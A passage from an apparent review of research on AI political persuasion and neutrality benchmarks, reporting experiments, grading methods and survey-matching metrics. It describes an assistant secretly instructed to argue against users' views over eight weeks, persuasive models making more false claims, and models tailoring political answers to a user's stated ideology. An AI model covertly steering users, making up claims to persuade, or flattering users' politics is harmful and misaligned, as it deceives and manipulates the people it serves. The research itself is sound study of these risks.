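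Post-training and instructions affected persuasion more than model size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in pretraining would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The most effective of eight instructions, to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

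Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion during real election campaigns. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 Americans talked before the 2024 presidential election with a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved up to 10 points in similar experiments. The largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People probably hold weaker opinions about such a measure than about Trump.

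Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters, on ten British policy issues. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, had spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

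| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced, points | AI's lead over them, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching did not reliably improve debaters' results, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage in text therefore seems to come largely from the amount of material it can produce.

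Telling a model to argue from information does not always make it more persuasive, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the 2025 instruction to do so in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, the instruction made no detectable difference on average and made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive. The same experiment compared models with a campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3. These figures are changes in the share of people who support the policy, so they are not comparable with average movements on a 100-point scale.

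Facts also did poorly in one British experiment on refugees. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that corrected misconceptions with one that placed people in a refugee's situation through role-play. Role-play raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 points more than a chat about everyday life did, while corrections made no detectable difference. In Kenya, both raised support, and role-play again had the larger effect. A later British study with a two-week follow-up found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Although support for helping refugees rose in the first British experiment and in Kenya, people's general perceptions of refugees did not detectably change in either.

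The researchers designed this role-play to move people in one direction. It presented a viewpoint that many participants did not share, but there was no matching exercise from the perspective of, say, someone worried about pressure on local housing. An evaluator who counted unfamiliar viewpoints would credit the role-play with diversity and miss that it was one-sided.

### Persuasive models make more false claims

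Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 conversations. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But accuracy fell in many of the conditions that made models more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

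The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent would be inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

This does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one version of Llama to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the version given the ordinary information instruction. That comparison is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, a senior author of both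 2025 papers, told Scientific American that a model starts "grasping at straws" when it runs out of accurate evidence.

The errors can also fall more on one side. In all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, despite instructions to stick to facts. A two-sided answer could similarly give each side equal space but make most of its false statements when presenting one of them. Readers would then get a worse or more misleading case for that side.

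### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these experiments had people hold a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, examined what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

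The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of hidden persuasion. It shifted people by about half a point on a five-point scale. When the question was about a payment of $1,500 a month, the conversation raised the share of people on the side it argued for by 21 percentage points. Hidden persuasion raised that share by about 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

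The hidden assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to steer users towards economic topics. This limited reach explains only part of the small overall effect. The hidden instructions increased the share of people who saw at least one argument about basic income by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of only about 0.07 on the people the campaign reached. A passing mention is also a much weaker treatment than a conversation devoted to the subject. Users of the hidden version were slightly more likely to think that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

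These results suggest that secretly instructing a chatbot to persuade many people is less effective than the earlier experiments implied, at least for one issue and a cautious set of instructions. They do not settle what happens when users raise politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. That is a small share of a very large number of conversations, and in these conversations it matters most whether the chatbot presents one side or several.

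### One side or several

Few experiments have directly compared a one-sided assistant with a balanced one. Velez and colleagues did so before their main study, asking 2,922 participants to discuss social media with an AI assistant. They told the assistant to present social media favourably to half the participants and to weigh the pros and cons with the other half. Afterwards, the first group viewed social media more favourably than the second by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Because everyone discussed social media, we cannot tell from this comparison whether the balanced version also changed people's views.

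A smaller study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), tested three chatbots on 83 people. Of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 31 per cent for a balanced chatbot and 33 per cent for one that always agreed. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The opinion changes among the balanced chatbot's users may be good or bad, depending on the reasons for them.

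Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared models instructed to argue one side with the same models left to converse naturally. The instructions shifted opinion by more than 10 percentage points relative to natural conversation. In natural conversation, people did not detectably move towards the model's measured political position, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had declared meaningful in advance. This is better evidence of neutrality than a small study that fails to find an effect. But people can change their minds without moving towards the model's position, so the test captures only one kind of influence.

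Another way to show people several sides would be to have opposing AI persuaders compete to convince them. The experiments above mostly measure one persuader at a time, so they don't show whether two would cancel each other out. Giving both sides equal access to AI would not guarantee that they did. If effects added up, a campaign using the system whose effect Hackenburg and colleagues estimated at 15.9 points would still gain 6.5 points against an opponent using an average system. People may also respond differently to an argument once they have heard a reply to it.

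### Deliberative Polls as a standard

DeliberationBench addresses the problem of telling acceptable changes of mind from unacceptable ones when a chatbot influences people's views. Hewitt and colleagues take their standard from the Deliberative Poll, which is designed to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it in depth. A random sample of citizens takes the same survey before and after reading about the issue, discussing it and questioning experts. The main result is the change in average support for each proposal. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls.

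Two people who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that deliberation is a fair way to make up one's mind about it. The standard is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which opinions people ought to end up with. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that participants learn relevant facts, and that they change their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they accept. The procedure thus offers an answer to each of the worries they list about political tilt, truth and autonomy.

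Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three of the polls covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting reform. The fourth, which Meta commissioned, was about how AI chatbots should behave and supplied more than half of the proposals. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

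The models were not told to persuade. In the policy discussions, their only standing instruction was not to reveal which model they were, and participants received a suggested opening message that asked for a discussion partner. About 44 per cent of participants later reported that the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These averages count movement in either direction, and some of that movement occurs because people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time.

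Hewitt and colleagues tested whether proposals that gained more average support (or lost less) in the Deliberative Poll also tended to do so after AI conversations. They did, both for the American policy questions (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association, which suggests that discussing the topic produced it, rather than just using a chatbot or thinking about the questions again. However, the control group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so an association there would have been harder to detect. Testing directly whether the association differed between the two groups would provide stronger evidence.

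The six models had similar effects, and no difference between them was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. About 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study was likely to detect only large differences.

### The polls narrowed disagreement and the chatbots did not

A group's average rating can shift by the same amount whether its members move closer together or further apart. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. After one kind of discussion they rate it 5, 6, 6 and 7, and after another 2, 5, 8 and 9. Both discussions raise the average to 6, but the first brings the ratings closer together and the second spreads them further apart.

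Hewitt and colleagues measured the spread of opinions by their standard deviation, averaged across questions. It fell by 0.13 in the original polls. After the AI conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the American policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so it is unclear whether the conversations caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not detectably change after the AI conversations.

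Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than fellow citizens with opposing views would, but they did not test this. A more basic difference is that participants in a Deliberative Poll meet people who hold other views and have to answer them, while someone alone with a chatbot can stick to the arguments they already like. An experiment could separate these explanations by having some chatbots raise the strongest objection to whatever the user says.

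### How much the benchmark can prove

The association is evidence that AI conversations and deliberation moved average opinion in related directions. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show they did so by the same process. Citizens might come to support a proposal after questioning experts, while chatbot users come to support it because of a statistic the chatbot made up. The benchmark would count the two shifts as agreement because it does not check the models' claims.

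The association does not depend on how strongly a model influences people either. If every L_i became a + bL_i, where b is positive, the correlation with the polls would be the same. A model that doubled every shift, or raised support for every proposal by an extra half point, would therefore have the same correlation. Political bias could also look like the effect of deliberation, because a model with a crude bias towards one party could match a poll that happened to move its participants towards that party's positions.

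The benchmark could also wrongly count a model's influence as a failure. A model might have newer or better information than the poll's participants had, and move people in the opposite direction for good reasons. Hewitt and colleagues want evaluators to investigate each such case before counting it as a failure. They also note that someone has to choose the briefing material for a Deliberative Poll, that the deliberative ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that polls go out of date. They left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

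DeliberationBench advises developers not to train models to score well on it. The outcome of a Deliberative Poll carries weight because nobody fixed it beforehand and participants could reach any conclusion. A model trained to reproduce the published shifts would have a set outcome for each proposal, and would learn whatever methods of persuasion moved users toward it, even though that outcome came from deliberation.

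DeliberationBench addresses the fairness side of the persuasion aim. Each participant talks alone with a model and no group makes a decision, so despite its name, the benchmark does not test collective decision-making. It also does not measure how many viewpoints the models presented, so it cannot show whether viewpoint diversity made their influence better or worse.

### Designing a test of influence

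An experiment that could answer that question would randomly assign people to five groups. One talks with a model that argues for a proposal, one with a model that argues against it, and one with a model that presents several sides. The fourth talks with both one-sided models in turn, in random order, and the fifth talks about travel. Everyone rates the proposal before and after. For group g, the effect is

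E_g = (after_g − before_g) − (after_travel − before_travel)

Suppose the model arguing for the proposal raises support by 10 points, the model arguing against it lowers support by 9, and the several-sided model raises it by 2. The first two numbers show how far the models can move people on this issue. Whether the 2 points are acceptable depends on a standard of legitimate influence, which the researchers should declare before they collect data. If the standard is no net change, the several-sided model has a slight tilt. That standard may suit questions that depend mainly on values, but on others it penalises a model for telling people something true. If the standard is a recent Deliberative Poll in which support rose by 3 points, the several-sided model comes close, and the researchers should also check whether opinions converged as they did in the poll. Companies that promise not to sway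 users must choose a standard too.

To show that a model has no meaningful effect, researchers need to name the smallest effect that would matter, as Aldahoul and colleagues did. A rule of thumb calls for 16/d² people per group, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. Ruling out an effect of 0.1 standard deviations therefore takes at least 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 across five groups. Testing six models would take several times as many.

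Fact-checkers should rate the claims for each side separately, because an overall accuracy score can hide errors that mostly help or hurt one side. A follow-up after a month would show how much of the change lasts. The researchers could then reveal what instructions the model had, correct its false claims and ask for a final rating, to check that people changed their minds for reasons they accept. Someone who then drops the new opinion was probably not persuaded in a way they would endorse. Records of ordinary use, collected with users' consent, would show how often people have such conversations. Velez and colleagues want evaluators to measure this alongside how persuasive the conversations are.

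## Political neutrality tests used by AI companies and governments

Anthropic and OpenAI test their models for political bias by sending them politically slanted requests and having an LLM judge grade the answers. These tests are output metrics. They don't measure anyone's opinions, and a company can repeat them for every new model.

People discuss politics with chatbots often enough for the results to matter. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer site, touched on politics, public policy or social issues during one week before the election. In about 0.01 per cent, people asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share touching on politics reached about 10 per cent on Election Day, and that people were much more likely to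 ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests.

### The same request from two sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test made of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing positions. Some ask for a persuasive essay or a funny story, others for an assessment of the evidence or the model's own opinion. For the imaginary town, a pair might be:

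- Write a persuasive essay arguing that 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote.
- Write a persuasive essay arguing that 16-year-olds should not be allowed to vote.

The grader, originally Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both responses. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, it can judge that A is better, B is better, or the two are similarly helpful. Because the grader is a language model, it assigns each verdict a probability, and the pair passes if the probability of "similarly helpful" is above one half. The grader compares essays on evidence and persuasiveness, and stories on originality and craft.

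Suppose the model writes four strong paragraphs for votes at 16 and four equally strong paragraphs against, and neither essay mentions an objection. The pair passes, although a resident who asked for one of the essays would read only one side. The pair would fail if one essay had four paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. The test therefore measures steerable pluralism with symmetry, meaning that the model must be able to argue either side equally well on request. It does not measure whether the essays are faithful to the people who hold each view. Two equally shallow essays could pass even if supporters and opponents of votes at 16 did not recognise the arguments as their own.

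A model that refused both requests would also treat the two sides alike, so Anthropic reports refusals separately. It also reports a score for "opposing perspectives", for which a grader rates how much a response acknowledges counterarguments, caveats and uncertainty. The ratings run from 1, for a direct and confident argument, to 5, for a response so hedged that its position is hard to find, and only 4s and 5s count. This makes the score an awkward measure of viewpoint diversity, because an essay full of vague caveats would count, while one with a single clear paragraph on the best objection might get a 3 and be left out.

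### High scores and one-sided answers

In the first published results, from November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 Maverick on 66. The ranking is less informative than it looks. Anthropic tested the Claude models with their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Newer scores from Anthropic (2026) show how much this can matter:

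| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 86.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude.ai | 95.7% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | 97.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude.ai | 99.0% | 60.2% |

The system prompt raised Sonnet 5's even-handedness by 9.5 points, almost twice the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in the first results.

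Sonnet 5.5 also shows that a model can score highly for even-handedness while giving many one-sided answers. Without a system prompt, 97.9 per cent of its pairs were even-handed, but only 41.4 per cent of its answers acknowledged other points of view enough to count. At least 56.5 per cent of its answers therefore belonged to even-handed pairs but did not acknowledge other views enough to count. That may be what users wanted, since many of the prompts request an argument for one side. A one-sided answer could teach a good deal to someone who asks for the case against their own view, but people who ask only for arguments they already accept will not see any others.

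Scores have risen over the past year. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Most of that gain came from prompts that asked for funny stories with a political point or asked the model to convince the user of something. Mythos 5.1 also refused fewer prompts, 2.1 per cent compared with 5.1 per cent for Mythos 5.

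Because these scores are so close to 100, the choice of grader matters a great deal. In 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed in 92 per cent of cases, but most pairs pass, so the two graders would often agree by chance. Anthropic also reports their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, a statistic that corrects for chance. Together the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 82 per cent of pairs. Human graders agreed 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise.

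The disagreements between graders were partly about what counts as even-handed. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs in which one response said little more than that the issue is complex and people disagree. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs when Claude failed them. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which model did the grading.

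*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) later found a wider spread. It adapted Anthropic's procedure and had three judges from different developers grade the same pairs of texts. The share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 per cent, depending on the judge. A difference of two or three points between companies therefore means little unless the same judge graded both.

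### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

Anthropic's test looks for a difference between two answers, while OpenAI's compares each answer with a standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

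GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the responses from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five axes. The examples in this table are invented:

| Axis | Example from the town | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Putting a resident's worry about "immature" voters in scare quotes | Respect for the user's view |
| User escalation | Meeting an angry question about teenagers' rights with angrier language | Influence |
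| Personal political expression | Stating "the voting age should be 16" as the model's own opinion | Influence |
| Asymmetric coverage | Explaining why people say yes and leaving out why others say no | Coverage |
| Political refusals | Declining to discuss the voting age without good reason | Coverage |

The axes for influence assess how an answer is written, not how it affects readers. An answer that states no opinion and keeps a calm tone can still change readers' views substantially, since the most persuasive instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was to supply facts and evidence. Asymmetric coverage comes closest to testing for viewpoint diversity, and would penalise an answer that omits a legitimate view. But it does not apply to requests for a one-sided explanation, the kind used in many of Anthropic's prompts. A model could therefore do well on OpenAI's test and still write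 much better essays for one side than for the other.

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. The bias was usually a personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

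OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If politics came up as often in ChatGPT responses as in American conversations with Claude, the upper limit would be about 0.17 per cent of political responses. This is still low, although it depends on the same LLM judge.

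### Tests in other countries and languages

Before Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology tested Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok on 107 issues, such as whether to nationalise schools or cut taxes (Chalmers, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). The researchers gave each model 77 writing tasks per issue, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. This produced just over 148,000 texts, or about three for each combination of model, issue and task. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal and compared the results with the positions of Sweden's political parties.

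No party clearly benefited, and the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced texts, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The models largely complied when the researchers told them to argue for or against a proposal, which suggests that people can still steer a model that is moderate by default.

The middle of a party system is a doubtful standard for neutrality because it moves when the parties move. A model could also score in the middle by writing neutral texts on every issue or by siding with the left on taxes and the right on crime. Only an issue-by-issue breakdown would distinguish these cases. Classifying a text as neutral does not show whether it presents several viewpoints or hardly any.

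Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether the position of a model's neutral writing on a topic stays the same across languages. They had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten from a neutral prompt. Software converted each passage into numbers representing its meaning, learned to distinguish the model's arguments for the position from those against it, and placed the neutral passages on a scale between them. The average placement of the neutral passages is the model's "neutral point" on that topic in that language.

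Amayuelas and colleagues attribute 62 per cent of the systematic variation in neutral points to language, 26 per cent to topic and 12 per cent to the choice of model. Someone who asks in Greek and someone who asks in Spanish may therefore get accounts that lean differently, and switching models will do little to fix this. A single correction for each language would not work either, because two languages whose neutral points differ on one topic can match or reverse order on another. The researchers translated each set of short prompt phrases only once, so some of the difference between languages may come from the wording of the translations rather than the languages themselves.

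Those percentages describe only the systematic variation, which is 12 per cent of the total. The other 88 per cent arose among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, mainly because the prompts differed in wording, genre and focus. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of a model's overall position.

The same study shows that an average score can hide imbalance on particular topics. The judge it used rated 85.5 per cent of all pairs even-handed, but only between 60 and 75 per cent of those on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction in all 11 models. Anthropic's score gives every pair equal weight, so a model that is unfair about immigration can still score well if it is fair about obscure regulations.

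### Models that follow the user's politics

A neutral model should not change its position because of who is asking. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models and ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They changed one signal of the user's politics at a time and scored each answer's position on a five-point scale.

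Some pairs of questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers moved towards the side that uses the term, and the average gap between the two wordings was 0.74 points. Other pairs differed in their assumptions, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. Their average gap was 1.14 points, but part of it may reflect agreement with the assumption rather than a different position on policy.

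Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed models. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 per cent.

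The researchers also described the user to the models before asking a survey question, leaving the question itself unchanged. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference to the answers, but stated ideology made a large difference. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The two closed models in this comparison also adapted to the user, though less than most of the others. Real users may reveal their politics more gradually, and the experiment covered only single questions, so the effect in long conversations could be larger or smaller.

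A resident who says they are conservative and asks about the voting age has not asked for a conservative answer. If a model gives one anyway, it is steering them. The answer may express their view, but they learn less about the other side and may take the agreement as independent confirmation.

Anthropic's paired prompts could miss a model that flatters liberals and conservatives with equally good answers, because the grader should find the two answers similarly helpful. OpenAI's escalation and coverage axes are more likely to catch this behaviour because they apply to each answer separately. To measure it directly, an evaluator has to keep the question fixed, vary the information the model has about the user and compare the positions in the answers. The Chalmers researchers left users' history out of their experiment and plan to study it next.

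### What the US government requires

Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The campaign's central document, an executive order of 23 July 2025 titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

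The order's stated purpose is to make AI output reliable. It cites, among other problems, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Of the four aims, it comes closest to fair influence, because it opposes developers slanting what users read without the users' knowledge. It calls for output without slant but not for diversity, so a model could comply by answering questions about the voting age with one sentence of fact or by setting out every position in the town.

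Under the exception for visible judgements, a developer can build in a point of view and still comply if users can readily find out about it. This disclosure protects users who read it, but it does not give them another viewpoint.

The order's examples of ideological bias concern diversity, equity and inclusion, with no matching examples from the right. A paired test would expose this kind of imbalance in a model by comparing its answers to equivalent requests about progressive and conservative dogmas.

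The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models. They must also obtain documentation from the vendor, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and a way for users to report problematic output. The guidance does not set a passing score on any neutrality test. It applies to agencies as customers and does not directly govern the chatbots that companies offer to the public, although a vendor may prefer to maintain one version for everyone.

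### Can a model be neutral?

One argument for neutrality is that any slant in AI systems could reach a very large audience. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, expects these systems to become the main way people get political information. Anthropic also argues that a model which makes a better case for one side, or refuses to engage with some arguments, fails to respect its users' independence and does not help them form their own judgements.

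Simple definitions of neutrality fail, however. Stray notes that a model trained to have no effect on beliefs would have to lie to stop people changing their minds. Accuracy is not enough either, because a selection of true facts can mislead. Stray proposes defining neutrality by whether people on each side of a dispute approve of the model's output.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no definition of neutrality can make an AI system completely neutral. People disagree about what counts as neutral, and bias enters through training data, the design of the system and its interactions with users. For example, a model writing about immigration has to choose a term for the people concerned, and each side may think the term favours the other. Deciding which questions are contested is also a political judgement, because it determines when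 the model presents more than one view.

Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose ways for developers to approximate it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer avoids taking a side but withholds information. Presenting a range of reasonable views informs people, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Disclosing a model's slant helps only people who understand the disclosure.

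The impossibility argument is a convincing objection to claims of perfect neutrality but a much weaker objection to testing. A model that writes an essay for one party and refuses to write one for the other is less neutral than a model that writes both, whatever the right definition of neutrality is. A rise in score from 95 to 99 per cent is harder to interpret, because the score depends on how many kinds of difference the evaluator counts. Anthropic acknowledges that fewer pairs of answers would pass if its grader compared more of their features.

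Fisher and colleagues also suggest pursuing neutrality across the market, by letting users see the leanings of many different models and choose between them. No single model would then have to be neutral, but the models would need to differ from one another. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the average of ten models' neutral points could predict how an eleventh model's neutral point varied across languages and topics, with a correlation of 0.61. A user who consulted several models for balance might therefore find much the same slant in each.

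## Matching public opinion: OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and their successors

Surveys offer another standard for a model's answers, because they record how many people hold each position. Researchers test a model for distributional pluralism by asking it a survey's questions and comparing its answers with the public's. In the imaginary town, where residents split 60, 30 and 10 per cent between "yes", "no" and "local elections only", a model gets a perfect score if it gives those answers in those proportions.

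### From a survey question to a distance

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, obtained a distribution of answers from a model without generating any text. They gave the model a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it assigned to each option's letter as the next token. They then excluded the option to refuse and scaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. If the letters for "yes", "no" and "local elections only" have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0, the model's distribution is 90, 10 and 0 per cent. The human distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, weighted where possible to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

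The simplest way to compare two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The model's 90, 10 and 0 per cent differ from the town's 60, 30 and 10 per cent by 30, 20 and 10 percentage points. Half the sum of these differences is 30 points, a distance of 0.3, so 30 per cent of the model's answers would have to change to match the town. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no answer in common.

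Total variation counts every mismatch equally, which is a problem when the options form a scale. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always gives the second option and a model that always gives the last one both have a total variation distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale each answer has to move. It is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Dividing by the maximum of 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives alignment scores of 0.67 and 0.

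*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measures similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores the order of the options. In the town example, the distance is 0.33 with base-2 logarithms, so the similarity is 0.67. Later researchers have not settled on one measure, and *Mind the Gap* (2026), on public opinion in Asia, uses three. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same distance on the same questions.

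### The first two benchmarks

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in the Pew Research Center's American polls, with separate results for 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics, the models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

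Pretrained models best matched the opinions of people with moderate politics and lower incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models best matched those of people who were liberal, educated and well off. All the models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. The newest model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 per cent. Most Democrats approved of him, but that figure leaves out those who didn't.

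GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, extended the method to other countries with 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. The one Anthropic model they tested was closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When they asked the questions in Russian, its answers were still not closest to those of Russians. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it.

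These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the questions and the method.

### A mirror that no single user sees

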